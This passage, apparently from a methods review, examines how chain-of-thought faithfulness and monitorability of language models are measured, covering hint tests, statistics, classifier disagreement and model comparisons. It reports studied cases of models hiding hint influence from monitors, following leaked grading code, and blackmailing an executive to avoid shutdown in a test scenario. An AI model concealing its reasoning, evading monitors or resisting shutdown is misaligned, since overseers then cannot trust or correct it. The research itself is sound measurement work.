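A hint rate of 24% is enough for a useful test. On 2,994 questions, it would give around 700 chains of thought to score, and on 198 questions, nearly 50. The tests were therefore still informative for wrong hints. They had become much less informative for correct hints because the models made too few mistakes on MMLU and GPQA, not because the models ignored hints.

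The comparison with older models is less certain because Redwood could not reproduce the original results for DeepSeek R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often in Redwood's test than in Chen and colleagues'. Redwood ran some of the questions through a second provider and got the same results within noise, so the provider was probably not the cause. If an unknown difference in method lowered the rate for R1, it may also have lowered the rates for newer Claude models, in which case part of the apparent decline since 2025 would be an artefact.

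An automated research system ran nearly all of Redwood's experiments, which humans had designed, and the team was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions. For the newest models, the judge saw only a summary of the chain of thought because the companies do not release the full text.

### Scores that divide by a small effect

Some scores need far more runs than a simple rate does. For a single patient with the same number of runs in both conditions, the monitorability score of Bürger and colleagues simplifies to

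M = L / (C₁ − C₀),

up to a maximum of 1. C₁ is the number of correct answers with the attribute in the prompt, C₀ is the number without it, and L is the number of correct answers whose chain uses the attribute in its reasoning. The denominator is a small difference between two large and noisy numbers.

Suppose the attribute raises accuracy from 42% to 50%, a total effect of 0.08, and the true score is 0.5. With 1,000 runs in each condition, the expected counts are L = 40, C₁ = 500 and C₀ = 420, which give a score of M = 40/80. The standard deviation of C₁ − C₀ is about 22, so the difference could easily be 102 instead of 80, which would lower the score to 0.39.

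With 100 runs, the expected counts are 4, 50 and 42. The difference of 8 between the last two now has a standard deviation of 7, so in many repetitions the difference would be close to zero or negative, and the score would be meaningless.

This is why Bürger and colleagues set their threshold for the total effect at 0.08. They calculated its worst-case performance for two sample sizes. A false positive is an attribute that passes the threshold despite having no effect.

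| Runs per condition | False positives | Standard deviation of M, true score 0.5 | Standard deviation of M, true score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14% | 0.21 | 0.096 |
| 1,000 | 0.018% | 0.082 | 0.033 |

The thyroid task's 500 patients and 22 attributes make 11,000 combinations. If none of the attributes had an effect, up to about 1,500 combinations would pass with 100 runs, and about two with 1,000 runs. Each of these false positives would look like a monitoring failure, because there is no reason for a chain of thought to mention an attribute that had no effect.

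A significance test for each case could have replaced the fixed threshold, but an estimated effect can differ significantly from zero and still be too imprecise to divide by. Measuring an effect of 0.02 with the same relative precision as one of 0.08 takes 16 times as many runs, or 16,000 in each condition.

A standard deviation of 0.082 for one patient is tolerable because each published score is an average over at least six patients. With six patients, the noise from runs falls to about 0.082/√6 ≈ 0.03. With only 100 runs per patient, it would be about 0.09. Real differences between the patients add further variation.

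Bürger and colleagues compute error bars that cover both sources of variation. They use a *bootstrap*, which estimates a result's uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data. In each of 10,000 repetitions, they resample the patients, then each patient's chains of thought, and reapply the threshold. They do not report an attribute if fewer than 90% of the repetitions leave enough qualifying patients for a score, because the result would depend on a few borderline cases.

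### Error that more data does not remove

All of these calculations assume that the researcher can tell whether a chain of thought acknowledges an influence. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested that assumption with 10,276 chains of thought from 12 open models. In every case, the model had changed its answer to match a wrong hint. Three classifiers then judged the same chains:

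| Classifier | What it does | Chains judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | searches for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "according to the metadata" | 74.4 |
| Patterns plus judges | passes chains without a match to three language models, which vote | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | judges whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7 |

Sampling noise can't explain the differences. The 95% interval was 81.9 to 83.3% for the patterns with judges and 68.8 to 70.6% for Sonnet, and the gap between the two rates is 12.9 points. A hundred times as much data would make the intervals ten times narrower but wouldn't close the gap.

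The classifiers disagreed most about hints in which the user suggests an answer. The patterns with judges classified 97.3% of the chains with these hints as faithful, compared with 53.9% for Sonnet. In 883 cases only the patterns with judges classified the chain as faithful, and in 2 cases only Sonnet did.

They gave the same verdict on 56.5% of these chains, which sounds better than it is. Two classifiers with those rates would agree on 53.7% by chance alone. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

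κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06.

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. The highest value for any type of hint was 0.42, for leaked grading code.

Even the ranking of the models changed with the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the patterns and judges but seventh with Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. For DeepSeek R1, the three classifiers gave 91.6%, 94.8% and 74.8%.

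Young attributes the disagreement to different definitions. A pattern search detects whether the model mentioned the hint, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on it. A model that writes "the user thinks it's A" and then argues for A at length has mentioned the hint, but a reader may be unable to tell whether the argument or the suggestion decided the answer.

Two judges can disagree even when they use the same definition of faithfulness. Redwood gave the same prompt to Claude 3 Opus and the newer Opus 4.8, and the older model judged R1 to be much less faithful. In one case, R1 was asked what a doctor should do when a competent patient refuses insulin. It repeatedly concluded that the doctor should respect the refusal, noted that the leaked grading code accepted a different option, and chose that option. Opus 4.8 counted the chain of thought as faithful because R1 had cited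 the code and changed its answer. Claude 3 Opus counted it as unfaithful because R1 had argued against relying on the code.

More data stops being worthwhile once the sampling margin is smaller than the gap between classifiers. With faithfulness rates around 75%, the margin shrinks to Young's 12.9-point gap at about 42 scored chains. For user suggestions, where the gap was 43.4 points, this happens at about four chains.

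Young recommends reporting the range of results from several classifiers. Human labels can also limit how wrong a judge could be, but how tight that limit is depends on the number of labels. For each monitoring failure they found, Bürger and colleagues checked by hand ten chains that the judge had labelled as not using the attribute, and their labels matched the judge's every time. Ten correct verdicts are still compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, so a 26% error rate could account for the whole failure. Qwen3-8B had four clear failures on the medical tasks, so there were 40 checks in total. If the judge is equally reliable on all four, its error rate is at most about 7%, and the score for sex could rise from near zero to about 0.4 but not to 1.

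## Reasoning runs that fail

A model can get an item wrong for reasons unrelated to what the experimenter changed. A *failed run* is a reasoning run that hits its length limit, ends without a readable answer, or reaches a wrong answer through an ordinary mistake. A model told to answer immediately can also fail by refusing to.

### Four causes

The table shows what each kind of failure does to a test that counts it as a wrong answer.

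| Cause | p0 | p1 | Measured effect of disturbing the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hits the token limit | unaffected | too low | too small, or too large if disturbed runs are longer |
| Answer is unreadable | too low if this happens without reasoning | too low if this happens with reasoning | too small, or too large if disturbed runs are harder to read |
| Model refuses to answer immediately | too low | unaffected | too large in deletion tests, where a refusal looks like a changed answer |
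| Ordinary mistake midway | unaffected | lower, and correctly so | too small, or too large if the test starts only from successful runs |

Suppose a corrupted step makes a model recheck its work, so that the share of runs hitting the limit rises from 10% to 30%. The model answers correctly in 90% of the runs it finishes, with or without the corruption. If unfinished runs count as wrong, measured accuracy falls from 81% to 63%. The corrupted step did influence the model, but the 18-point drop isn't evidence that the model took its answer from that step.

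Counting refusals as wrong answers can wrongly place an item in the usable window. If a model would be right half the time when answering immediately, but refuses to do so in 70% of runs, its measured p0 is 0.15, which falls below a cutoff of 0.2.

An ordinary mistake reflects the model's real accuracy, but the other failures depend partly on the setup. Dhoot and colleagues got a readable answer from the pretrained version of OLMo-3 in about 55% of runs. The share rose to over 99% when they presented each question as part of a document of worked solutions.

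Failed runs can also look like concealment. The same pretrained model appeared to conceal the hint in 78% of the cases where it followed the hint, corrected for chance. Some of its replies consisted of the planted letter with no reasoning. Others gave the answer before the steps, or rambled for tens of thousands of characters and then guessed. A judge that checks for a mention of the hint will mark all of these replies as concealment. Dhoot and colleagues treat the 78% figure as weak evidence and base no claim on it.

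### How failed runs dilute an effect

Suppose a share f of runs would fail whatever the experimenter did to the text. These runs are wrong with and without the disturbance, so

observed drop = (1 − f) × drop among the other runs.

The number of runs a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drop. If the variance stayed the same, the test would need 1/(1 − f)² times as many runs, or 2.8 times as many at f = 0.4.

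The variance usually changes too. In the next table, corrupting a step lowers accuracy from 90% to 60% among the runs that would not fail anyway. The last column uses the formula from the previous section, with power set to 80%.

| Share that fails anyway | Accuracy, intact (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Observed drop (points) | 1/(1 − f)² | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1 | 29 |
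| 0.1 | 81 | 54 | 27 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 48 | 24 | 1.6 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 54 | 36 | 18 | 2.8 | 116 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 24 | 12 | 6.3 | 225 |

At f = 0.4, the test needs four times as many runs, because accuracies closer to 50% are noisier. If the corruption had lowered accuracy from 60% to 30% among the other runs, the test would need only 2.3 times as many.

The relative drop is one third in every row. Reporting it makes models with different failure rates easier to compare, but doesn't restore the lost power.

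Removing failed runs can restore power, but only if the experimenter identifies them by something that happened before the disturbance. Removing runs that fail afterwards can introduce bias. For example, a corrupted step might make the model loop until it hits the length limit on exactly the items where it needed that step, and dropping those runs would hide the effect.

### Starting only from successful runs

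Experimenters often start from runs that reached the right answer, because corrupting a chain that already led to a wrong one reveals little. Selecting runs this way causes a drop in accuracy separate from any effect of the corruption.

Suppose p1 is 0.6 on every item. An experimenter runs 100 items, keeps the 60 that the model solved, and reruns those from the start, unchanged. The model will solve about 36 of them, so accuracy on the selected items falls from 100% to 60%. If the experimenter had also corrupted a step, they could have wrongly attributed the whole 40-point drop to the corruption.

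The false drop is smaller when items differ in difficulty. The expected accuracy on the second run is

(average of p1²) / (average of p1).

If p1 is 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the other half, this comes to 0.45/0.6 = 75%, which is a false drop of 25 points. If the model always solves 60% of the items and never solves the rest, there is no false drop.

Selecting questions that a model got wrong creates a false rise in accuracy when the model tries them again. METR found this when Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved some of the questions it had missed the first time.

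Keeping only correct runs can also exclude many unfaithful chains from a study. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) analysed 1,303 chains from four models. Human annotators had judged 45% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, but only 14% of those with right answers. A study of correct runs alone would have missed 233 of the 340 unfaithful chains. Annotators may be more inclined to distrust reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, which would exaggerate the difference.

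### A test that started from correct runs

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, selected 7,691 correct runs by Gemma-2-9B, a small open model. They corrupted a single step at one quarter, one half or three quarters of the way through the chain, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. On arithmetic problems, they changed a number or an operator. On the other tasks, they inserted verbal errors, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right.

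Errors after the corruption were more common on harder tasks. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows how often the model would go wrong if it started again and all questions were equally hard.

| Task | Accuracy on all questions (%) | Wrong after a corrupted step (%) | Wrong on a fresh run, equal difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 86.5 | 3.9 | 13.5 |
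| MMLU (exam questions) | 74.8 | 22.3 | 25.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9 | 40.9 | 42.1 |

Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning affects the answer on hard tasks but not on easy ones. But ordinary mistakes would also make reasoning appear to matter more on harder tasks. The last column overstates how many mistakes to expect, because questions differ in difficulty and the model continues from a chain that had been going well. If a model always picks its most likely next token, continuing an untouched chain should reproduce the original answer.

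Their statistical analysis is ambiguous in the same way. Task difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation the analysis explained, and the type of corruption for 0.8%. One would expect this if difficulty determines how much the text matters, but also if many errors are ordinary mistakes that have little to do with the corruption.

The corruptions clearly cause some of the wrong answers. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer repeated more of the words introduced by the corruption than continuations that ignored it. On the multi-step arithmetic task in BIG-Bench Hard, verbal errors led to wrong answers at most 24% of the time, while changes to the calculation did so 64.5% of the time. If the two sets of runs were otherwise similar, ordinary mistakes explain at most 24 of those 64.5 points, and the changed calculation explains at least 40.

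The number of other errors caused by the corruption is less certain. Two annotators checked a sample of BIG-Bench Hard continuations that a keyword rule had classified as following the corrupted step, and judged that 40% did not follow it. If this held for all such continuations on that benchmark, the rate would fall from 41% to about 25%, close to the 22% on MMLU. Jia and Mu say the disagreement does not change the direction of the gradient.

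### The undisturbed control arm

An experimenter can measure the false drop directly:

1. Cut a successful run just after the step to be tested.
2. Let the model continue several times with that step unchanged. This is the *undisturbed control arm*.
3. Replace the step with its corrupted version and let the model continue the same number of times.
4. Subtract the accuracy after corruption from the accuracy in the control arm.

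Suppose 80% of the control continuations reach the right answer, compared with 45% after the corruption. Accuracy drops 55 points from the original 100%, but the corruption accounts for only 35 of them. Both arms start from the same selected runs, so luck in the selection affects them equally.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) provide figures for such a control arm in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, although they aimed to improve voting among a model's answers. They cut each run off after 75% of its tokens and let the model continue with nothing altered. Across five reasoning models and four benchmarks, right answers recurred in 45.0% to 95.5% of cases, and wrong answers less often, in 14.0% to 61.7%.

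| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy from the start (%) | GPT-OSS-120B, right answers that recur (%) | Ministral3-14B, accuracy from the start (%) | Ministral3-14B, right answers that recur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 34 | 66 | 9 | 56 |
| HMMT 2026 (mathematics) | 59 | 88 | 27 | 75 |
| Brumo 2025 (mathematics) | 71 | 84 | 42 | 76 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 79 | 96 | 35 | 77 |

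GPT-OSS-120B lost a third of its right answers on the science problems even when it was given three quarters of a successful chain. Right answers recurred less often on problems the model found harder, so the false drop is largest where reasoning would seem to matter most. The recurrence rates cover only problems that the model solved on some runs and failed on others, so the losses on a whole benchmark would be smaller.

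The recurrence rates are also well above the accuracies of runs from the start. A control arm that restarts from the beginning would therefore overcorrect in a test that changes a late step, so each cut point needs its own control.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this kind of comparison to every sentence. They ran a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems and selected ten problems that it solved 25 to 75% of the time. For each of these, they took one correct and one incorrect chain, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with continuations in which the model replaced it with something different.

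One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts with 20, from five digits of four bits each, but the correct answer is 19 because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. The model's chance of reaching 19 falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which introduces the plan to convert the number to decimal. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence does not reveal the change, because it has not yet done the conversion.

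Accuracy estimates from 100 continuations are still noisy. At an accuracy of 50%, the difference in accuracy between two sets of 100 has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Even if none of the 144 sentences had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would flag about seven of them.

### When any edit changes the answer

An untouched control arm shows how much answers vary by chance, but any edit, even a harmless one, can also change the model's reasoning. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this on medical triage questions, with ten answers per version of each case. It compared answers after a meaningful change to the case with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt and with answers to a harmless paraphrase. Comparing only with the unchanged prompt would have substantially overcounted real effects. A disturbance test could likewise include a third arm in which the experimenter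 rewords the step without changing its meaning.

A model can also ignore an edit because the edit doesn't fit the surrounding text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a scenario in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's chain of thought. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

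The pattern did not hold for mathematics, where 9% of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the text that followed, compared with 32% of the model's own. The best kind of edit therefore depends on the task.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its content, because the model can write it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore looked at continuations in which similar content never returned. Selecting continuations by what happened after the deletion may bias the result. If the model moves away from blackmail for some other reason, it is less likely to mention its leverage over the executive again, which could make the deleted sentence look more important than it was. This bias is unlikely to affect their main finding, that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect, because it would probably have made the effect look larger.

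### Scoring answered runs or all runs

When a run gives no answer, the researcher can leave it out (*answered-only scoring*) or count it as wrong (*all-runs scoring*). Dhoot and colleagues used answered-only scoring for their main map of reasoning gains, then recalculated it with all-runs scoring. The two maps were broadly similar, but some gains changed considerably.

Counting missing answers as wrong increased the gains for OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b. These models often failed to answer when told to respond immediately, which lowered p0. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on the hardest repeated-rule hints, the gain became −0.25, because the model often used up its token budget before answering. Since p0 can't exceed 1, p1 was at most 0.75, so at least a quarter of the reasoning runs failed. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had small negative gains of −0.09 and −0.06 on two levels of the deduction hints.

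The next table uses invented counts to show how both changes arise. The last column gives the accuracies that would be possible if every run had produced an answer.

| Model and condition | Runs | Answered | Right | Answered-only (%) | All runs (%) | Possible range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, without reasoning | 100 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20–70 |
| A, with reasoning | 100 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 97 | 97–99 |
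| B, without reasoning | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B, with reasoning | 100 | 40 | 38 | 95 | 38 | 38–98 |

Model A's reasoning gain is 59 points with answered-only scoring and 77 with all runs. Model B's gain changes from +35 to −22.

Answered-only scoring measures how often a model is right when it gives an answer. It can stand in for the model's ability only if the missing runs are no harder than the rest, which is doubtful when long calculations are the ones that run out of tokens. All-runs scoring measures how often the model gives a right answer with a particular prompt and token budget. A larger budget might turn Model B's negative gain positive, so the negative gain doesn't mean that reasoning makes the model worse at the problem.

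In an earlier post about the experiment, Dhoot notes that all-runs scoring is arguably more relevant to safety, because a deployed model that can't finish a computation within its budget has failed to do it. This argument is good when applied to runs with reasoning but weaker for immediate answers, because counting refusals as wrong can overstate how much the model needs its chain of thought.

To show that an item is in the usable window, a researcher should be cautious and count missing answers as right in runs without reasoning and as wrong in runs with reasoning. Model A's gain could then be as low as 27 points (97 − 70), and its p0 could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70. A prompt that gets the model to answer would narrow that range, but more runs of the same kind would not.

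### What to disclose

Readers can apply whichever rule suits their question if a study reports, for every condition:

- how many runs it started, and how many ended in a right answer, a wrong answer, an unreadable answer, a refusal or a cut-off;
- the token limit, and whether the disturbance made runs longer;
- whether it selected runs or items by their outcome, and how often the undisturbed control arm reached the right answer from the same cut point.

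A paper should also say whether its software retried failed runs. If the software silently repeats a run until it gets a readable answer, the result is answered-only scoring, even if the paper says it counted every run.

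## Comparing models tested on different problems

A researcher comparing how faithfully two models reason can either give both the same items or choose items for each model so that both have the same reasoning gain. On the same items, written reasoning will usually help one model more than the other, so the same test result means different things for each. Matching the reasoning gain requires giving the models different items.

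Ignoring the mix of items can produce a difference between models that behave identically. Suppose Models A and B are both 50% faithful on easy items and 90% faithful on hard ones. Hard items make up 80% of A's usable set and 20% of B's. Their scores are

A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

The mix can also hide a real difference. If B were 5 points more faithful than A on both kinds of item, it would score 63% and still look much less faithful than A.

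Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates in two towns whose residents differ in age. They use *direct standardisation*, which gives each age group the same weight in both towns. Here, giving easy and hard items equal weight puts both models at 70%. But if A's set has 60 items, only 12 are easy, and giving those 12 half the weight widens A's 95% margin of error from about ±10 to ±15 points. If A had no usable easy items, standardisation would be impossible.

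### Shared items that every model can solve

One design gives every model the same items, using only those that all the models can solve. Because the wording, topic and hint are identical, the researcher can compare the models item by item, which removes much of the noise from differences in difficulty between items.

Dhoot and colleagues did this when they tested successive training stages of OLMo-3. They used the 100 hardest of the MMLU-Pro questions that each of the four versions answered correctly in at least half of its runs. In the table, net following is the rate of choosing the hinted option with the hint minus the rate without it. Concealment is corrected for chance.

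| Version | Follows the hint (%) | Conceals it when following (%) | Net following with reasoning (points) | Net following without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 11 | 78 | 4 | 11 |
| After example answers | 19 | 43 | 19 | 30 |
| After preference training | 15 | 57 | 11 | 9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 10 | 51 | 7 | 19 |

A different choice of questions can't explain the rise in concealment from 43% to 57%. The chains also changed. After training on example answers, the model often worked out the right answer, then wrote that the planted one differed and that it would defer to it. After preference training, it tended to find a new derivation that led to the planted answer and present the result as its own.

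Even when models are tested on the same questions, written reasoning can affect them differently. It reduced net hint-following by 11 points after training on example answers but slightly increased it after preference training. The scored runs also differ, because concealment is measured only in runs that follow the hint. There were about 380 such runs after training on example answers and about 200 after reinforcement learning, and they may come from different questions.

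The definition of concealment also affects the order. Dhoot and colleagues report that 48% of the chains marked as concealing after example answers still named the planted metadata, as did 76% after reinforcement learning. If naming the metadata counted as disclosure, concealment would be roughly 22% and 12%, and the final version would look more open instead of less. That count is probably too generous, because the final version often cited a success rate in the metadata, not the planted answer.

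The weakest model limits which items a group can share. The pretrained version's accuracy was the main obstacle to assembling the 100 questions. Four versions of one model may still share enough items, but unrelated models may not. In the earlier example with two abilities per model, only 8 of 1,000 items were in the windows of both a model and its successor.

A test can be informative for one model and uninformative for another even when both answer the same questions. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on the same 100 algebra questions from AQuA, and two experts labelled each chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Agreement beyond chance between these labels and the results of the early answering test, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.09 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.05 for GPT-4o-mini. The test therefore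 did no better than guessing for GPT-4o-mini. One possible reason is that this model needed its reasoning steps less, but the study does not report accuracy without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini also had few unfaithful chains, which makes its kappa imprecise.

### Items matched on reasoning gain

A researcher can instead give each model its own items and match the sets on reasoning gain. Matching p0 and p1 separately is better, because very different accuracies can produce the same gain. An unchanged answer after deletion is then equally strong evidence for every model, and no model has an advantage because its items are easy for it.

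Matching difficulty to each model means that the models get items with different content. If Claude Opus 4.8 gets repeated-rule hints because it can decode multiplication hints immediately, while another model gets multiplication hints, their scores may differ because the hints differ. Using one problem generator at different settings reduces this effect. For example, a weak model might get sums of 12 numbers and a strong one sums of 40.

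Longer sums also need longer chains of thought, which may affect the score. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* cites evidence from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests by Guan and colleagues, that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma wrote less than the corresponding Gemma model on all of those tests, so their similar scores are hard to interpret. Matching on gain could likewise make scores hard to interpret by giving the stronger model tasks that require more text.

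Dhoot and colleagues' main experiment equalised only part of the gain. Each model had its own 60 GPQA questions, chosen with a filter that set a similar minimum for p1 but did not control p0. The question sets could also differ considerably. If a strong model qualified on 180 of 198 questions and a weak one on 100 of those 180, random draws of 60 for each would share only about 20 questions, and the weak model's set would probably be easier. The large difference in concealed following between GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b may therefore be partly due to the different questions.

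Matching can also remove an effect researchers want to measure. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studied Ouro, a family of models that pass each token through the same layers several times. More passes give the model more computation before it writes each token, so it may need its written reasoning less. The researchers put the right answer in the prompt as the user's guess and told the model not to reveal that the guess had influenced it. On logic puzzles, the monitorability score of the 1.4-billion-parameter version fell from 77.9% with four passes to 41.8% with eight. In one puzzle, where the prompt warned of a monitor, the model referred to the guess in its chain of thought 22 times with four passes, 6 times with six and never with eight.

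If the deeper version says less because it needs to write less, a matched design would give it harder puzzles, and the drop might disappear. Someone deciding whether to replace one version with the other needs to know what a monitor would miss on the same work, and should test both on the same puzzles. Someone studying whether extra depth makes a model less open about reasoning that it does need should choose puzzles on which both versions gain equally from the chain. Wang and colleagues found that neither accuracy nor chain length explained the decline, but these measures don't show how much each version needed its chain.

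### A curve for each model

A researcher can plot each model's faithfulness against its reasoning gain and compare the curves rather than single scores. Models A and B from the first example would have the same curve, rising from 50% on easy items to 90% on hard ones, and the 24-point gap would disappear. If two curves cross, a single average would not show that one model is more faithful when it hardly needs its reasoning and the other when it needs it a great deal.

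The comparison is valid only over the range of gains covered by both models' items. If every item in A's set has a gain above 0.6 and every item in B's has a gain below 0.4, any comparison requires extending at least one curve beyond its data. Estimating each curve also takes many items. Dividing 60 items into five bands leaves 12 per band, for a margin of up to ±28 points. Fitting a smooth curve uses all 60 items together but requires assuming the curve's shape.

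Noise in the gains flattens the line. An item with a lucky measurement appears too far to the right, and one with an unlucky measurement too far to the left. For a straight line, the measured slope is on average the true slope multiplied by

variance of the true gains / (variance of the true gains + variance of the measurement error).

Suppose p1 is 0.9 on every item and p0 is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The measured slope is then about 56% of the true slope with four runs per condition, and about 93% with 40. Two models with the same true curve can therefore appear different if one has more runs per condition or if its gains are less spread out.

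Dhoot and colleagues came close to this design when they plotted how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it against the gain from reasoning. Each point in their plot is one model with one kind of hint, so each model has at most five points. The plot shows no correlation overall, but this does not mean that each model's curve is flat, because a rise in some models could cancel a fall in others.

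### Scores that choose their own questions

Some widely used scores are calculated from a different set of questions for each model, even if every model starts with the same ones. One comes from MonitorBench, a collection of monitorability tests. For each question, Wang and colleagues calculate a score of the same form as Bürger and colleagues' M, with the hint in place of the patient's attribute. They then average the scores for only the questions where the total effect is positive.

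When the hint is the right answer, a question that the model always solves by itself can't have a positive effect. Stronger models therefore lose easy questions from their average, and this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 60 simple questions and 40 intricate ones:

| | Simple questions | Intricate questions | Average over qualifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | none qualify | 80% | 80% |
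| Weak model | 60% | 85% | 70% |

The strong model ranks higher, although the weak one is more monitorable on every question that the two can be compared on.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem when they compared loop depths within Ouro by keeping only questions with a positive effect at all three depths. They state no such restriction for their comparison of Nanbeige4.2-3B, another looped model, with six ordinary models. They found no evidence that the looped model was less monitorable. When instructed to conceal the hint, it averaged 78.8%, compared with 66.2% to 79.3% for the others.

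These averages give every task equal weight, so a task with few qualifying questions can have a large effect. About two thirds of Nanbeige's 9.3-point lead over GPT-OSS-20B came from the logic task, which started with only 50 questions. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash both scored 66.67% on engineering, and GLM scored 33.33% on science. Exact thirds like these would be unsurprising if only a few questions qualified.

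Chance also affects which questions qualify. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times. If a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time, it will do better with the hint than without it in 36% of four-run comparisons. At 90% accuracy the figure is 24%, and at 100% it is zero. Like the false positives in the thyroid task, these questions tend to lower the average, and they lower it most for models with middling accuracy. More runs don't solve this, because any difference above zero counts. With 30 runs, a useless hint still appears helpful about 45% of the time at 50% accuracy. A higher threshold, like the 0.08 that Bürger and colleagues use, excludes most of these questions if there are enough runs.

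Guan and colleagues' tests use another score, which multiplies the share of influenced runs that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced runs that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. These tests also filter questions by whether the intervention changed the model's behaviour. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the tests to a new language model, describes using 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without, with separate responses for filtering and scoring. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) leaves out cases where the intervention meaningfully changed behaviour in less than 5% of instances. Under either rule, the sets that remain can still differ between models.

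Sometimes a model has no cases that can be scored. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on one of Guan and colleagues' datasets, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) ran six of the tests on twelve models and used resampling to estimate the uncertainty. On a test that gave models a reason to answer questions about hazardous knowledge wrongly, all twelve had a defined score in only 29.6% of the resamples, because in the rest at least one model had no qualifying questions. A ranking that depends on whether a model has any qualifying questions is too fragile to interpret.

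A researcher can check for these problems by publishing the questions that qualified for each model and recalculating the ranking on only the questions that qualified for every model. If the order changes, the original ranking depended partly on which questions each model was tested on.

### Does unfaithfulness rise with difficulty?

The mix of easy and hard items matters mainly because faithfulness can vary with difficulty. Shen and colleagues report that it does. On LogiQA, their annotators judged 18.18% of chains unfaithful on easy problems and 38.25% on hard ones. This is the opposite of the pattern in the invented example of Models A and B, so testing a model on more hard items could also make its faithfulness score too low. Shen and colleagues also say that models are more often unfaithful on very easy problems, because they justify answers they already have, but these two figures don't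 show that.

The paper does not define what makes a problem easy or hard. A difficulty rating could come from the exam, from the average accuracy of the four models, or from each model's own accuracy. Only the last would measure how hard a problem is for a particular model. Even that rating would not measure reasoning gain, because a model can fail a hard problem both with and without reasoning.

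Wrong answers may explain much of the gap. Across all four datasets in the study, annotators judged 52% of chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of chains with right answers. If the models got every easy problem right and half of the hard ones wrong, these rates would give 23% unfaithful on easy problems and 38% on hard ones, close to the LogiQA results. This explanation assumes that the rates for LogiQA alone are similar, which they may not be.

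The annotators could not see the model's internal process, so their labels depend on how they read signs in the text, such as skipped steps and unexplained reversals. A skipped step may be unfaithful, or it may accurately reflect an error in the model's reasoning. Models make more errors on hard problems, which gives annotators more chances to confuse the two.

### From selected items to other tasks

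Items in the usable window are not typical of a model's work. If 30% of a workload is in the window and the model is faithful on 90% of those items, its overall faithfulness could be anywhere from 27% to 97%, because the test doesn't measure the other 70%.

A reasonable argument still supports generalising to other demanding tasks. If a model has to write out its reasoning because one forward pass can't do enough computation, the subject of the problem should matter little. The complex-hint result held broadly across models from six families, although the hints were artificial. Dhoot and colleagues add that the work people delegate to AI systems in research is becoming hard almost by definition, and that dangerous capabilities plausibly lie at the edge of what a model can do. On this view, items that require reasoning are a better guide to the tasks that matter for safety than a random sample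 of exam questions.

With a curve for each model, the argument becomes a formula. The expected score on a new task is

the sum over all gains g of (share of the new task's items with gain g) × (faithfulness at gain g).

This method works only if a given gain corresponds to the same faithfulness on the old and new items. The thyroid experiment shows how this can fail, because a model may need its reasoning to make the diagnosis but not to take account of the patient's sex. The looped models give another reason for doubt. When they were instructed to conceal, monitorability fell with depth on three of the eight tasks and stayed fairly stable on the other five, although all eight planted information in the prompt in a similar way.

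The results for twelve models in the study by Van Deventer and colleagues show how much a ranking can depend on the test. The table gives results for five of the models, with uncertainties of one standard deviation.

| Model | Hints on science questions | A reason to answer wrongly on hazardous-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 ± 0.04 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
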